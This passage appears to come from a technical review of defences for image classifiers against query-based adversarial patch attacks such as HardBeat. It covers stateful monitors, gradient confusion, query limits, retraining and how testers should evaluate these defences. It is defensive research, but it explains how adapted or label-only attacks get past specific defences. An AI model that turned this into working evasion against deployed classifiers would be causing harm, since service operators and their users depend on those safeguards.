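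False alarms limit every monitor of this kind. With a looser definition of "similar", a monitor catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary customers, such as someone who uploads several photographs of the same product. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. At a million queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly flagged queries daily.

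Newer monitors have a similar weakness to Blacklight's. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested several with an attack adapted to them. Detection rates fell substantially and the attack succeeded more often. Randomly cropping and resizing each picture before classifying it cut the attack's success rate by up to 26.5%. The tests used attacks that add faint noise, so the benefit against patches is unknown. Cropping could help more against HardBeat because its patch always sits in the same place, or less because the patch is much stronger than faint noise.

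A monitor that looks for a series of queries can catch an attacker only while they are developing the patch, because using the finished patch takes only one query per picture.

*Counter-Samples* describes a defence that keeps no record of queries. The defender optimises a slight alteration to each incoming image to counter the attacker's aim, and the model classifies the altered version. Across ten query-based attacks, the defence raised the average attack failure rate from 13% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 3.5% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10.

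### Gradient confusion, and why it doesn't extend to labels

Another group of defences alters the scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, start from the fact that a score-based attacker infers a direction from small changes in the model's confidence. Their defence leaves the classifier alone and changes the probabilities it returns:

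1. It computes how the gap between the top two labels really depends on the pixels.
2. It looks for probabilities, close to the true ones, that would make an attacker infer a direction as different as possible from the real one.
3. If the top label has changed in the process, it restores it.

Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, and inference takes about 15% longer. Javeri and colleagues tested untargeted attacks that add noise to single pictures, with up to 1,000 queries each. Square Attack, a random search that changes square regions, is one of the strongest:

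| Pictures and network | Attack | Success without defence | Success with gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square Attack, limit on total change | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square Attack, limit per pixel | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BruSLeAttack, few pixels changed | 79.8% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Bandits, limit per pixel | 87.1% | 35.7% |
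| ImageNet, vision transformer | Square Attack, limit per pixel | 97.9% | 33.8% |

They also tried two attacks adapted to such defences on the vision transformer. The better one succeeded on 30.1% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary Square Attack in the table. The paper doesn't specify whether the adapted attacks had the same limit on noise, but if they did, adapting them brought no improvement and the test was weak.

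The most obvious adaptation is to ignore the scores. Gradient confusion keeps the top label by design, so HardBeat would receive the same labels from the defended model as from the undefended one, and its direction estimates, stored patches and final ASR would not change. Javeri and colleagues tested no label-only attack because they considered score-based attacks generally stronger. That is true against an undefended model, but may not be when the scores are misleading.

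The argument depends on the defender being able to return the right label with probabilities that suggest the wrong direction to the attacker. If the system returns only a label, the defender can mislead the attacker only by changing that label. If a fixed rule decides when to change it, the defended system is another classifier with its own boundary, and a patch that crosses this boundary is a successful attack on the system people use.

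Another defence is to return wrong labels at random, but this makes the service much less accurate for ordinary users. If the service flips 10% of HardBeat's decision values, the useful part of the direction estimate shrinks by a fifth, and the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many noises to compensate. Ordinary users get a wrong answer one time in ten. A defender could limit the errors to pictures near a boundary, where the attacker learns most, but some honest users send such pictures too.

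*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) presents another defence against score-based attacks, after showing that adapted attacks could bypass the best earlier defence of this type. The new defence also perturbs the model's output scores, so a tester should test it against attacks that use only labels before relying on it.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and retraining

Returning only the label is the simplest response to score-based attacks. It is also at least as secure as gradient confusion, because an attacker who gets misleading scores can discard them and use the labels. Gradient confusion still gives users some measure of confidence, though a distorted one. On ImageNet, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others, more than any of the four other defences for which Javeri and colleagues report this shift. A customer who needs reliable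 confidence, for example to decide which pictures a person should check, may be no better off with these scores than with labels alone. HardBeat shows that hiding scores slows an attacker but doesn't make a weak model safe.

Query limits work in the same way. They would stop many attacks that need tens of thousands of queries, but the 240 queries that were enough against the commercial services are hard to distinguish from normal use. A per-account limit also does little against an attacker with many accounts. Limits are still worth having because they are easy to add and make the more robust class pairs harder to attack.

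To address the model's weakness to patches, Tao and colleagues propose fine-tuning it on correctly labelled pictures that contain patches made with HardBeat. They cite earlier work in which training on generated patches made models more robust without reducing their accuracy, but they leave the experiment with HardBeat to future work.

Retraining the model on HardBeat's patches could help, because HardBeat finds the class pairs that an outsider could exploit, so the owner knows where to concentrate. But the patches for each pair all sit in one place, and the model may learn to ignore those patterns while remaining vulnerable to others. The owner can also use the model's gradients to make many more patches, in many positions, in the same computing time. HardBeat is therefore probably more useful for testing the retrained model than for supplying the training data. The test must attack the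 new model from the beginning, because the failure of old patches is little evidence that new ones would fail.

How well HardBeat works on a hardened model is unknown. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) criticises research on black-box attacks for testing mostly against weak defences, and Tao and colleagues' evaluation is open to the same criticism. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) found that defences which react to queries are needed as well as a hardened model to counter label-only attacks, but that attackers can adapt to these reactive defences too. A sensible order is to harden the model first, then add limits and monitoring.

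### What a defender should measure

The tester should measure clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary pictures) with the defence switched on, and count false alarms as errors. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, clean accuracy was about ten points lower with voting over small views than with masking, a loss that would affect every user even without an attack. The tester should also report running time. On one graphics card, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture with a vision transformer that took 17 without the defence. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy fell from 62% to 44%.

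**Accuracy under an adapted attack.** The attack should query the defended system from its first random patch onwards. Tao and colleagues adapted HardBeat to Blacklight, but tested PatchCleanser and SentiNet on patches made without either defence in place. Those patches were enough to expose a failure, but if the defences had stopped them, that would have been little evidence that they could stop an adapted attack. The tester should report how often the defended system gives the correct label, gives the target label and refuses to answer, since a patch that causes constant refusals can also do harm. If the defence changes scores, the tester should include a label-only attack. If the defence has a certificate, the tester should report certified accuracy on clean pictures separately from ordinary accuracy on patched ones.

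The tester should give the patch's share of both the picture's area and its width, because "7 by 7 pixels" means little without the size of the picture. The tester should also give the patch size and shape that the defence assumes. On 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the area, but 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one 2% square, but 45.8% against two 1% squares. HardBeat did about as well with a strip of 3 by 16 pixels as with its usual square, so an attacker can easily get past a defender who plans only for squares. A certificate for a 2% patch gives no guarantee against one that covers 4.79%.
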